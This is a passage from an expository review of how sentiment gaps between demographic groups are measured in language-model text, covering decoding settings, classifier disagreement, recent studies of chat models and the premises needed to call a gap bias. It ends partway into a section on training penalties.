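Temperature is one of several decoding settings, which determine how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. Two others discard unlikely tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to removing the smallest pieces of a stick and stretching the rest back to the original length.

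An invented example shows how sampling settings can reverse a sentiment gap. Suppose only three words can follow "The woman was" and "The man was", with sentiment scores of 1 for "kind", 0.5 for "quiet" and 0 for "cruel". After "The woman was", the probabilities are 0.40 for "kind", 0.25 for "quiet" and 0.35 for "cruel". After "The man was", they are 0.35 for "kind", 0.40 for "quiet" and 0.25 for "cruel".

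| Setting | Average for the woman | Average for the man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | −0.025 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.790 | 0.600 | +0.190 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.000 | 0.500 | +0.500 |
| Top-p with p = 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.733 | −0.200 |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, so the differences come from the sampling settings. Greedy decoding always picks "kind" for the woman and "quiet" for the man, so the high probability of "cruel" for the woman has no effect. Top-p sampling removes "quiet" for the woman and "cruel" for the man, which makes the gap eight times as large as it is at temperature 1.

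Akyürek and colleagues found a reversal of this kind for toxicity. With ten new tokens, GPT-2's texts were more toxic about men than about women at a temperature of 0.6 but not at 1.0. Greedy decoding gave unusually high female/male ratios, but it produces only one text per prompt, so those ratios come from a twentieth as much data. With beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and keeps the most probable one, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65 depending on the number of candidates and the text length.

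### The Amazon study of decoding

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues tested these settings more systematically in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* and included sentiment among their measures. They used the small version of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They tried nine values of p from 0.1 to 0.9, ten values of k from 10 to 2,000 and six temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9. At each setting, they generated 100 texts per prompt and cut each to one sentence. The prompts were BOLD's gender prompts and Sheng and colleagues' templates, extended to 11 groups.

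A text counted as negative in sentiment if VADER scored it −0.25 or below, and Sheng and colleagues' classifier measured regard. The share of texts with negative regard varied widely within a single group. With top-k sampling, between 17.4% and 36.3% of GPT-2's texts about Christians had negative regard, depending only on k.

More diverse sets of texts were also more negative. Dhamala and colleagues measured diversity by how evenly a set of texts spreads over different three-word sequences. This measure's correlation with the share of negative texts was above 0.83 on the templates and above 0.90 on BOLD, for both sentiment and regard.

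The gaps between groups shrank as the sampling settings allowed more variety, because negative text increased fastest for the groups that had the least of it. The table gives the share of outputs with negative regard for the template prompts.

| Model and setting | Groups | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature | Women and men | 15.6% and 26.6% | 28.1% and 32.9% | 11.0 → 4.8 |
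| GPT-Neo, top-p | Christians and atheists | 14.2% and 37.6% | 34.9% and 45.5% | 23.4 → 10.6 |

A developer could therefore halve a gap by raising the temperature, and readers would see more negative text about both groups.

The settings also changed which group received more favorable text. GPT-2 wrote negative text less often about Christians than about Muslims when p was below about 0.65, and more often when p was higher. With GPT-Neo, the sentiment ranking of text about Black and White people reversed at a k of about 250. Two groups' shares are always close near the point where their order reverses, so chance may have affected the exact values of p and k at which this happened.

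More diverse sampling probably produces more negative text because strongly negative words are seldom the most probable next word, so strict settings filter them out. Dhamala and colleagues tested part of this explanation by counting words that appeared on a list of 4,783 negative words. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words in GPT-Neo's texts rose from 0.34% to 1.67% for Christians and from 2.26% to 2.63% for atheists. Looser settings did let in more negative words, especially for Christians, but this doesn't show that the words' low probability is the cause.

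They also checked whether the classifiers were mislabeling diverse text because its quality was lower. On 164 texts that people had rated as low quality, the classifiers' scores still correlated with human labels, at 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. Swapping words around in good texts barely changed the share of negative labels. This second check is weak for sentiment, because VADER mostly adds up scores for individual words, so word order has little effect on the result.

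They did not test another possible explanation for the narrowing gaps. At a p of 0.1, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, so 100 texts from one prompt are nearly identical. With ten templates per group, the comparison would rest on about ten distinct texts, and differences between groups would be large by chance. Looser settings produce more distinct texts and so smaller chance differences. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which measures political bias, similarly finds that greedy decoding can look more stable than it is, because the uncertainty reappears as sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

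An earlier comparison seems to contradict the Amazon result. For *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021), Sheng and colleagues generated text from GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet with four decoding methods. On Huang and colleagues' two fairness scores, beam search and greedy decoding, which produced the least diverse text, looked the fairest. On regard ratios, however, top-p sampling was less biased than top-k but more negative, as in the Amazon study. Part of the conflict may arise because Huang and colleagues' scores are unsigned, so more varied text can raise them by chance. Sheng and colleagues warn that none of the measures accounts for the text's diversity.

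### Do newer models show the same sensitivity?

No study seems to have repeated Akyürek and colleagues' full set of comparisons for sentiment on chat models from 2025 and 2026. Several studies have tested one setting at a time, mostly with other measures of bias.

Temperature often matters less in these tests than it did for GPT-2. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests models that play video-game characters, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 changed its bias score by at most about 5%. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how six models shifted their answers according to the asker's apparent politics. The direction of the shift was the same for every model whether the test used one response, four responses or greedy decoding.

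Other results are less consistent. *DIF* (2025) found that temperature made implicit-bias scores noisier, with no clear pattern across models. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, found that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as temperature increased from 0 to 1, while the measures of generated text went up and down.

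Temperature may affect chat models less because their probabilities are more concentrated. If one token has a probability of 0.95, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 makes little difference. None of these studies tested that explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 series accept only a temperature of 1, so the effect of temperature can't be tested on them.

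*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) found that changing the prompt changed how models ranked on social bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) asked six open models which pronoun fits a person with, for example, long hair. Mentioning gender in the prompt or phrasing the prompt as an instruction made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Making gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests shifted the bias scores and sometimes reversed them.

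Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned how people write about gender in test-like contexts, but they did not examine the training that might have caused this. If they are right, a template that resembles a bias test could understate the sentiment gap in ordinary use.

Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, found similar average sentiment disparities across seven types of question. They asked 23 commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to explain news stories to users who stated an identity. The questions included how the news affects the user and how the user should feel about it. The average disparity in VADER scores was between 0.503 and 0.521 for all seven types. But this measure is also unsigned, so the similar values don't show that the direction of a gap was stable, and a large chance component could make them look alike.

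Different measures still give conflicting results on newer models. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran BOLD on eleven Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, with ten continuations per prompt. Sentiment was slightly more positive for African Americans than for European Americans, by at most 0.03. Toxicity was higher for African Americans in all eleven models, and the difference was significant in nine. Both can be true because a model can write more positive text on average and still produce more of the rare toxic texts. This is a different problem from two sentiment classifiers scoring the same words differently.

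Diffusion language models, a newer kind of model, add further settings. They start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, so the user can choose how many to fill per step and in what order. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) tried 24 combinations of settings on three such models and measured how often the models' answers followed stereotypes. Each model's bias score changed by more than 40%, and the models' ranking changed too. After one kind of training against bias, one of the models, LLaDA, could rank first, second or third, depending on the settings. A reduction in bias at one setting may therefore not hold at another.

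### Real behaviour or measurement error?

Changing the temperature changes the model's distribution over continuations, and with it the expected gap Δ. A measured gap that varies with temperature can therefore be accurate at each setting. Similarly, GPT-2 may really write more negatively about Muslims than about Christians at one value of p, and the reverse at another.

The reply is right about prompts, length limits and decoding settings, which all change the text that readers see, but wrong about the choice of classifier. When VADER and DistilBERT give opposite gaps for the same texts, the model's behaviour is fixed, so at least one classifier has the direction wrong unless they measure different things. Human labels from each group can show which one is wrong, whereas averaging the two classifiers would only combine a good measurement with a bad one.

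Averaging does make sense for settings that change the text, if the weights reflect how people use the model:

average gap = Σ w(s) × Δ(s),

where w(s) is the share of use at setting s and Δ(s) is the gap there. Suppose the gap is −0.06 in short answers and +0.04 in long ones. If 80% of answers are short, the average gap is −0.04. Equal weights would give −0.01, which describes nobody's experience in particular. The separate gaps should still appear beside the average, because people who mostly get long answers see a gap in the opposite direction.

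Picking a single setting is reasonable when a product always runs at that setting. It is much less reasonable for a general claim about a model, and worst when the researcher picks the setting after seeing the results. With sixteen ratios to choose from, a researcher could support almost any conclusion about GPT-3's treatment of women, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could do this deliberately to hide a bias.

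### A table that shows whether a gap survives

Akyürek and colleagues recommend a table with a row for each combination of prompts and decoding settings, a column for each scoring tool, and a column for human ratings of a subsample. In their example, they left the human column empty and gave one ratio per cell. Signed gaps with confidence intervals would be more informative. The version below uses invented numbers to show the score for the woman minus the score for the man, with 95% intervals that account for the choice of templates.

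| Prompts | Temperature | New tokens | Classifier A | Classifier B | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 1.0 | 30 | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Set 1 | 0.6 | 30 | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.03) | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | – |
| Set 1 | 1.0 | 100 | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | – |
| Set 2 | 1.0 | 30 | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |

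The first row is the main setting, and each later row changes one thing. The gap remains with a lower temperature, longer texts or a second classifier, but there is no clear gap with the second set of prompts. The results support a claim about prompts like those in set 1, but not about the model's writing in general. The three rows for set 1 share the same templates, so they do not independently confirm the gap.

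Readers also need some details that don't fit in the cells:

- the exact model version, the date of access and any system prompt
- top-p, top-k and the rule for ending a text
- the number of templates and continuations, and how many outputs were empty or refusals
- whether the classifier scored the prompt as well as the continuation
- both groups' average scores at the main setting

Haque and colleagues add two control rows. One replaces the identities with labels such as "Group A" and "Group B", and the other repeats the same prompt with the same identity. If either produces differences as large as those between real groups, the result may come from the template or from chance.

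## What studies of recent models have found

Chat models given a fragment such as "The woman was known for" may repeat themselves, refuse to continue, or write in a positive tone whichever group the prompt mentions, so researchers have had to change the task. Several recent models write differently about different groups, but which groups get more positive text depends on the model and the task, and the gaps are small in the best-controlled studies.

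### Getting usable text from a chat model

For *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had language models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". Base models continued the two words directly. Chat models asked to finish the sentence kept producing the same few sentences, so the researchers put a random sentence from a collection of web text before the request. These random sentences shouldn't favour either opening on average. The researchers still usually had to discard 40% to 70% of the generated sentences as too short or too similar to others.

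Refusals are harder to handle because they can depend on the group. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025) asked models for essays on why one group is better than another, then reversed the groups. GPT-4 refused to explain why men are better than women at solving problems through innovation, but wrote the essay in favour of women.

Jeung and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how strongly each essay favoured the group named as superior, rather than its sentiment, on a scale from −1 (it favoured the other group) to 2. GPT-4o's own essays averaged 1.04 when the prompt favoured Black people over White people and 0.28 when it favoured White people. Llama 3's averages were 0.24 and 0.16, so this kind of caution varies a lot between models.

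A sentiment gap can arise simply because a model refuses requests about one group more often. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests about men and none about women, and that refusals score 0.3 while all other texts score 0.8. The average is then 0.65 for men and 0.80 for women, although the completed texts are equally positive. Dropping the refusals removes the gap but hides a real difference in treatment, so it is better to report the refusal rates separately.

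When a model's tone is uniformly positive, sentiment scores have less room to differ between groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five models explain unfavourable decisions, such as refused loans, to the people concerned. Every model used more positive than negative words on average. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) had three chat models continue BOLD prompts, and a toxicity classifier flagged almost none of the continuations. The tone can also come from the researchers' instructions. Haque and colleagues, for example, used a system prompt that asked for short, clear and empathetic answers.

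Most recent studies give the model a complete task. Shieh and colleagues asked for stories. Panda and colleagues asked ordinary questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home, and then asked the same questions about children with vision impairments. But the two versions call for different advice. Researchers have more control when they ask the model to summarize or explain a document, because they can change the group it mentions and keep the other facts the same.

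### "We are" and "They are" in 56 models

Hu and colleagues tested 56 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and collected about 2,000 usable sentences from each, half beginning with "We are" and half with "They are". A RoBERTa classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. For each model, one logistic regression estimated how much "We are" raised the odds of a positive sentence, and another estimated how much "They are" raised the odds of a negative one. Both adjusted for sentence length and word variety (the number of different words divided by the total). Repeating the analysis with VADER instead of RoBERTa gave similar results.

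| Source of the sentences | Odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Models, pooled | 93% higher | 115% higher |
| Human-written web text | 68% higher | 69% higher |
| ChatGPT in real conversations | 71% higher | 40% higher |
| 25 models in real conversations | 92% higher | 78% higher |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% higher | 82% higher |
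| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 361% higher | 550% higher |

As these are odds, not shares, 93% higher odds would raise a share of 30% to only about 45%.

The models probably learned the pattern from human text, which also contains it. The last two rows provide the strongest evidence for this. Both effects grew several times larger after the researchers trained the models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. When they trained a GPT-2 model on the same tweets without the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they", both effects fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it.

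Chat models showed weaker effects than base models, and in several the effects were not significant. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, because most chat models needed the extra sentence of context and base models didn't. Among the few models that could respond to both kinds of prompt, adding the context weakened both effects in Jurassic-2 and strengthened both in Google's text-bison. Hu and colleagues also compared models of the same size with and without training to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models wrote significantly less negative text about "they", but there was no significant reduction in positive text about "we".

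"We" and "they" are group pronouns, not demographic terms, so the study doesn't show how a model writes about women or Muslims. "They" may not even refer to people. Much of the "we" text on the web comes from organisations describing themselves, usually in flattering terms, so some of the difference may come from the type of text rather than hostility to outsiders. One BLOOM model produced what looks like a company's apology, beginning "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience", which the classifier counted as a negative sentence about the speaker's own group.

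### Changing one detail in a document

Rickman's study of care records comes much closer to testing a demographic term directly. Social workers in one London local authority wrote the 617 records, which describe older people's needs. Of these, 361 were originally about women and 256 about men. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation, then rewrote each record with the other gender. Rickman kept a pair only if the two versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting stop words and gendered words.

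Rickman had four models summarise both versions of the records at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Gemma, released in 2024, and BART and T5, from 2019. He scored the summaries with the regard classifier and with SiEBERT, a RoBERTa classifier that labels each sentence positive or negative. Both classifiers had passed his check on the original records, but a DistilBERT sentiment classifier had failed the check.

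The table gives the average score for women minus the average for men, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.0069 | +0.0420 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| BART | −0.0036 | +0.0094 |
| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.0100 |

Gemma's summaries were significantly more negative about men on both measures. SiEBERT classified roughly four more sentences in every hundred as positive when the summary was about a woman. T5's summaries were slightly more negative about women on both measures. BART's two gaps had opposite signs, and only the one from SiEBERT was significant.

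Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Its 95% interval for SiEBERT runs from about −0.014 to 0.003, which rules out an average gap as large as Gemma's for records like these.

These intervals may be too narrow and the p-values too small. The regression had a random intercept for each record but no random slope for gender, so it treated the six summaries of a record at different lengths as separate evidence about the gap. If all six carried the same information, the standard errors would be about 2.4 times as large. Gemma's SiEBERT gap would still be about four standard errors from zero, but its regard gap would no longer be significant. Rickman ran several other analyses, including one designed for repeated measurements, and reports that they support the findings.

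The two classifiers' scores for individual summaries were barely correlated (0.09). The word counts explain more about Gemma's gap. Its summaries used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women. The word "disabled" appeared 19 times, 18 of them in summaries about men, and "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women. Summaries about women more often began by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", so the word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 for men. SiEBERT has no neutral label, so how it labels such sentences could account for some of the gap.

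Gemma's summaries differed by gender mostly because the model left out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was not in the record.

Van den Bulck and colleagues separated the effect of a group label from the effect of the other facts in a document. They took 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment, school and law school. A statistical model had predicted a bad outcome for every person chosen. Each prompt to a chat model contained the person's details and the main reasons for the prediction. It also stated the person's real group, left the group out, or stated a different one. They scored each explanation from −1 to 1 by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing by the total of both.

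GPT-4.1's explanations to students had the clearest gap, with an average sentiment score of 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. The gap was not significant when the prompts left out the student's sex. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, the girls' average fell from 0.44 to 0.36, so the gap comes from the label rather than from differences in the students' records.

Labels also lowered sentiment scores for other groups. The score for GPT-4o-mini's explanations to older credit applicants fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt gave their age as 25. The score for its explanations to students fell from 0.44 to 0.38 when the prompt described their health as bad. For Mistral Large's explanations to younger students, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when the prompt included their age.

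One sentiment gap came from facts in the applications other than the gender label. Ministral 14B's explanations of women's credit applications had an average sentiment score of 0.03 even when the prompt labelled the applicants as men, compared with 0.12 for men's applications. The women more often had a negative bank balance, which the model tended to describe harshly, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

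When the real groups were stated, the only significant sentiment gap in about 50 comparisons between groups was between boys and girls in GPT-4.1's explanations. Most groups contained around 50 people, so the study could easily have missed smaller gaps.

Some unequal treatment also did not show up in sentiment scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant sentiment gap, but in the law school data it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those that included this statement covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

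### Role-play and stated identities

AlDahoul and colleagues found the most consistent racial gap, but in a very different task. They told four small models to play 12 characters, each aged 25 or 60, male or female, and White, Black or Asian. The models reacted to a headline by choosing one of three options on each of six scales, such as happy, neutral or unhappy. This format removes one source of error because no classifier has to score the answers, but it doesn't measure the tone of free text.

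The order of the options could affect the answer, so the researchers ran every prompt six times, covering every possible order. They kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. They also tested each headline with and without a statement that it was true or false.

Of the 92 comparisons between Black and White characters that they considered reliable, 84 showed a significant difference, and in 82 of those the models gave Black characters more negative reactions. The median odds ratio was 0.68 without the true-or-false statement and 0.61 with it. An odds ratio of 0.61 means that if half of the White characters' reactions were positive, about 38% of the Black characters' would be.

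The 92 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same 600 headlines and the six scales overlap in meaning. The consistent direction across models from four companies is more convincing. The only two exceptions came from Claude Haiku 4.5 when the prompt stated that a headline was false. Headlines about race, immigration or policing don't explain the pattern, since the median odds ratio was 0.61 for those headlines and 0.59 for the other 558.

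Reactions were also mostly more negative for Asian and female characters, though less consistently. Age had mixed effects.

A large change in overall tone didn't remove the racial gap. In a separate test without characters, stating that a false headline was false raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share of "confident" answers from 22% to 99.6%. In the test with characters, the same statement widened GPT-5.4 mini's racial gap in confidence from 0.14 to 0.59 points on a 0-to-2 scale.

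Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish tone from gaps between groups. To test whether giving a model a kinder personality makes it fairer, they prompted three chat models to continue BOLD sentences while acting as someone high or low in one of six traits, such as agreeableness. They then scored the texts with VADER and calculated the average absolute difference between groups.

The personalities often changed the tone. For many traits, both the high and low versions produced more positive text than the model's default. But the gap between groups changed significantly in only a small minority of the 144 combinations of model, personality and type of group, and chance alone would produce about seven significant changes. GPT-4o-mini's gap between racial groups fell from 0.152 to 0.037 with high agreeableness, and its gap between religious groups rose from 0.076 to 0.180 with high emotionality.

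Feng and colleagues conclude that personalities change the tone without reliably reducing the gaps, but the evidence is too weak to show that the gaps stay the same. For gender, each average came from 50 texts, and GPT-4o-mini's default gap of 0.170 had a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.300. The interval for a change in that gap would be about ±0.18, so even if a personality halved the gap, the change would usually not be statistically significant.

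Chance could also explain some of the default gaps. With 50 texts per group and scores this spread out, two groups drawn from the same distribution would differ by about 0.05 on average. Llama 3.1's gender gap of 0.064 is barely larger. The gaps for GPT-4o-mini (0.170) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.189) are well above 0.05, but BOLD's unmatched prompts could produce gaps of that size.

Ratings from a second scorer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave little support to the individual changes in the gaps. Its ratings of 3,891 of the texts matched VADER's on the direction of 76% of the changes in tone, but only 54% of the changes in the gaps. This check used just four prompts per group, so the estimates of the gaps were very noisy.

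Haque and colleagues tested 23 models with live news stories from the BBC and Reuters. Each prompt stated the user's identity, as in "I am Muslim". The researchers combined 42 identities with seven questions, so each model received 294 prompts per story.

The average unsigned disparity in sentiment over four batches of news was 0.489 for Anthropic's models, 0.517 for OpenAI's and 0.541 for Google's. A story about wages or pensions can affect a student and a senior citizen differently, so a difference in tone may be appropriate.

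The size of these disparities is also hard to interpret. One definition Haque and colleagues give is the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring identities. Under that definition, random variation alone would make the disparity about a quarter larger for a category with nine identities than for one with five. Yet the average disparities for all six categories, which have five to nine identities each, lie between 0.502 and 0.522. The researchers treat high scores as a reason for people to read the answers, not as proof of bias.

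### Do the results agree?

The studies used different scales and tasks, so the sizes in this table are not directly comparable.

| Study | Models tested | Direction | Size and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, BART, T5 | Gemma more negative about men, T5 about women | At most 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1; none found for Llama 3 |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large, Ministral 14B | GPT-4.1 more negative to boys; other directions vary | 0.07 for GPT-4.1 on a scale from −1 to 1; few significant gaps |
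| AlDahoul and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Nemotron 3 Nano | More negative for Black than for White characters | Median odds ratios of 0.61 and 0.68; nearly all significant results agree |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not given by the measure | Default gaps of 0.064 to 0.189 on a scale from −1 to 1; few clear changes |
| Haque and colleagues | 23 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not given by the measure | About 0.5 for every category of identity |

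The direction of the gender gap varied across studies. Gemma's care summaries and GPT-4.1's explanations to students were more positive for women and girls, but in the headline study, the models mostly gave female characters more negative reactions.

The results on race also depend on the task. The headline study found a consistent sentiment gap against Black characters, but Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant gap between white and non-white law school applicants, and Weeber and colleagues found a small gap on BOLD in favour of African Americans. These results can all be correct, because a model playing a Black man reacting to the news has to describe his feelings, while a model continuing a sentence about a named actor mostly has to give facts about a career. But no study in the table gave the same models all of these tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from differences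 between the models.

The two studies that changed a label in an otherwise identical document found gaps of fairly similar size. GPT-4.1's gap of 0.07 would be 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to Gemma's 0.042 on SiEBERT. Larger figures come from role-play, unmatched prompts and unsigned measures. The role-play effect may be real and large, because its direction was so consistent. The unsigned figures are weaker evidence, since chance and differences in topic can raise them.

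These studies tested no models released in the second half of 2026. AlDahoul and colleagues and Van den Bulck and colleagues both used Claude Opus 5.5 to check their papers, but the Claude models they tested were Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Some new papers test much older models. *From Minds to Models* (July 2026) compares the sentiment of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo about eight racial groups and a control, with only 14 answers per group from each model.

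Results for one model don't reliably predict results for another, even when the two are similar in age and size. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion) came out in the same year, but when both summarized the same care records, only Gemma's summaries changed with the person's gender.

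## When a sentiment gap counts as bias

Gemma wrote more negative care summaries about men, but that doesn't settle whether it is biased against them. A sentiment gap is a measurement, while "bias" usually means unfair treatment. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

1. The scores differ after the researcher swaps the demographic term.
2. The difference lies in the text and not in the classifier.
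3. It concerns how the text portrays the group.
4. Nothing about the context warrants it.
5. It occurs in uses that matter.

If all five premises hold, the model treats the group unfairly. Researchers can support the first two with enough templates, a swap test on the classifier and human labels for both groups. The rest also depend on judgements about meaning, facts and use. If any premise is false, this argument fails, but the model could still be unfair in a way that doesn't show up in sentiment scores.

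### Negative text that doesn't disparage anyone

Text can have negative sentiment without reflecting badly on the person it describes, as with the murder victim in Sheng and colleagues' guidelines. If prompts about Muslims often led to sympathetic stories about attacks on them, the sentiment gap would be real and would lie in the text, but premise 3 would be false. Gemma's gap raises a similar doubt, because its summaries sounded worse for men but also described their health problems more directly.

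The best way to answer the objection is to measure regard, or to ask people whether the texts make them think less of the group, because the objection fails if the texts do.

If they don't, there may still be a problem. One story about an attack doesn't insult Muslims, but a thousand stories in which Muslim characters are nearly always victims would give readers a narrow picture of them. Because that problem concerns the characters' roles, the evidence for it should be a count of roles rather than a sentiment score.

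### Differences that the facts support

Huang and colleagues had people rate the sentiment of 50 continuations of "Libya is" and 50 of "Iceland is", all from a model trained on news articles. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.291, which is probably too large to be due to chance. Someone could accept this result and still deny that the model is biased. Libya has had two civil wars since 2011 and Iceland has had none, so accurate text about Libya will often be grimmer. A model would have to play down the wars or invent troubles for Iceland to close the gap.

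The objection is even stronger for text about discrimination. An accurate continuation of "Under apartheid, Black South Africans were" has to be more negative than one of "Under apartheid, White South Africans were", so continuations with equal sentiment would misrepresent the history.

Equal treatment requires the same sentiment for both prompts in a matched pair. This standard conflicts with fidelity, which requires each text to fit the facts about its subject. Most existing tests favour equal treatment. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of them. Such a model would be wrong about the US military draft, for example, which has applied to men but not women.

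*Fairness through Difference Awareness* points out that prompts like "The woman worked as" leave open whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. If a model gives women and men different jobs in the same proportions as employment statistics, it meets the first standard but fails the second.

Facts justify a difference in sentiment for some prompts but not for others. Huang and colleagues' ten country templates include "Libya is", "People from Libya are" and one about a Libyan musician who is coming next week. Civil war is a good reason for grim text after the first, but a poor reason for unflattering text about Libyans in general and hardly any reason for gloom about the musician's visit. "The woman was known for" and "The man was known for" contain no fact that could justify a gap.

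Before looking at the scores, researchers can therefore pick out the prompts where they expect no justified difference between groups, and treat a gap as possible bias only on those prompts. Jeung and colleagues did something like this for their essay prompts. They preferred to ask why one group is better at running startups rather than why it runs more of them, because the question about numbers may have a factual answer. They also removed prompts that reflected documented differences between groups.

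A true statistic doesn't always justify text that reflects it. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) treat realism and harm as separate questions in *StereoTales*, a study of stories written by 23 models. Low income and less schooling are correlated in real data, but a model that keeps making its poor characters uneducated can still reinforce class stigma. The statistic describes a group, so a writer could still make an individual character different. A model's sentiment gap may also be in the direction the facts support but larger than they justify.

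Someone still has to decide which differences are relevant, and models often seem to default to equal treatment. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on questions where the right answer sometimes depends on the group. One question was whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or White Americans among college teachers. The correct answer in the key is Black Americans, who are underrepresented in that job. For sewing machine operators, where the balance is more even, the correct answer is neither group.

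Zhang and colleagues had the models decide whether the group should matter before answering. On questions where the group should matter, this two-step method scored highest in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They conclude that models can often recognise a relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is simpler.

The score covers only the questions where a distinction is correct, so a model that always favoured the disadvantaged group would get full marks. Opponents of affirmative action would also dispute which answers are counted as correct. But if the explanation is right, a sentiment gap of zero may result from a tendency to treat groups alike, even where the facts require a distinction.

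### Subtracting the negativity of a human-written text

One proposal for handling warranted differences is to let human writers set the standard. Haq and Saldías measure the negative regard in a model's response and subtract the negative regard in the Wikipedia text from which the prompt came, because some of those texts are negative for historical reasons. To compare two groups A and B, a researcher can subtract the gap in the reference texts from the gap in the model's texts:

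corrected gap = (m_A − m_B) − (r_A − r_B)

Here m is the average score of the model's texts and r is the average score of the reference texts. A higher score means more negative regard. The numbers below are invented.

| | Model's texts | Reference texts | Model minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Group B | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| A minus B | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

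The model writes more negatively about group A than about group B, but human writers do so by a wider margin. Relative to the human texts, the model has added more negativity to its texts about group B. Correcting for the human texts can also enlarge a gap. For GPT-2 on BOLD, the correction raises the gender gap in negative regard from 5.1 to 6.7 percentage points, because the Wikipedia originals were slightly more negative about men.

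This correction can mislead if the reference is itself biased. Suppose the facts justify a gap of only 0.05 in the example, and the other 0.10 of the reference gap comes from the human writers' prejudice against group A. The model's unwarranted gap is then 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, against group A. The corrected figure of −0.05 has the wrong sign because it subtracts the whole reference gap, including the part that comes from prejudice.

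Haq and Saldías acknowledge that Wikipedia has biases in coverage and viewpoint, such as a focus on the West, and that a short prompt has many valid completions. When a prompt had several reference texts, they appear to have used the one closest in meaning to the model's response. This avoids penalising a reasonable paraphrase but probably shrinks the difference between model and reference.

The corrected gap is still useful as a second result beside the raw gap. If both are in the same direction, the facts are less likely to explain the gap. If not, people who know the subject need to read some of the reference texts and judge whether their negativity is deserved.

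### What it costs to remove a gap

Not every sentiment gap is unfair. Huang and colleagues tried to train models towards having no gaps, and their results show why that is a poor goal.

They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective of predicting the next token:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness loss

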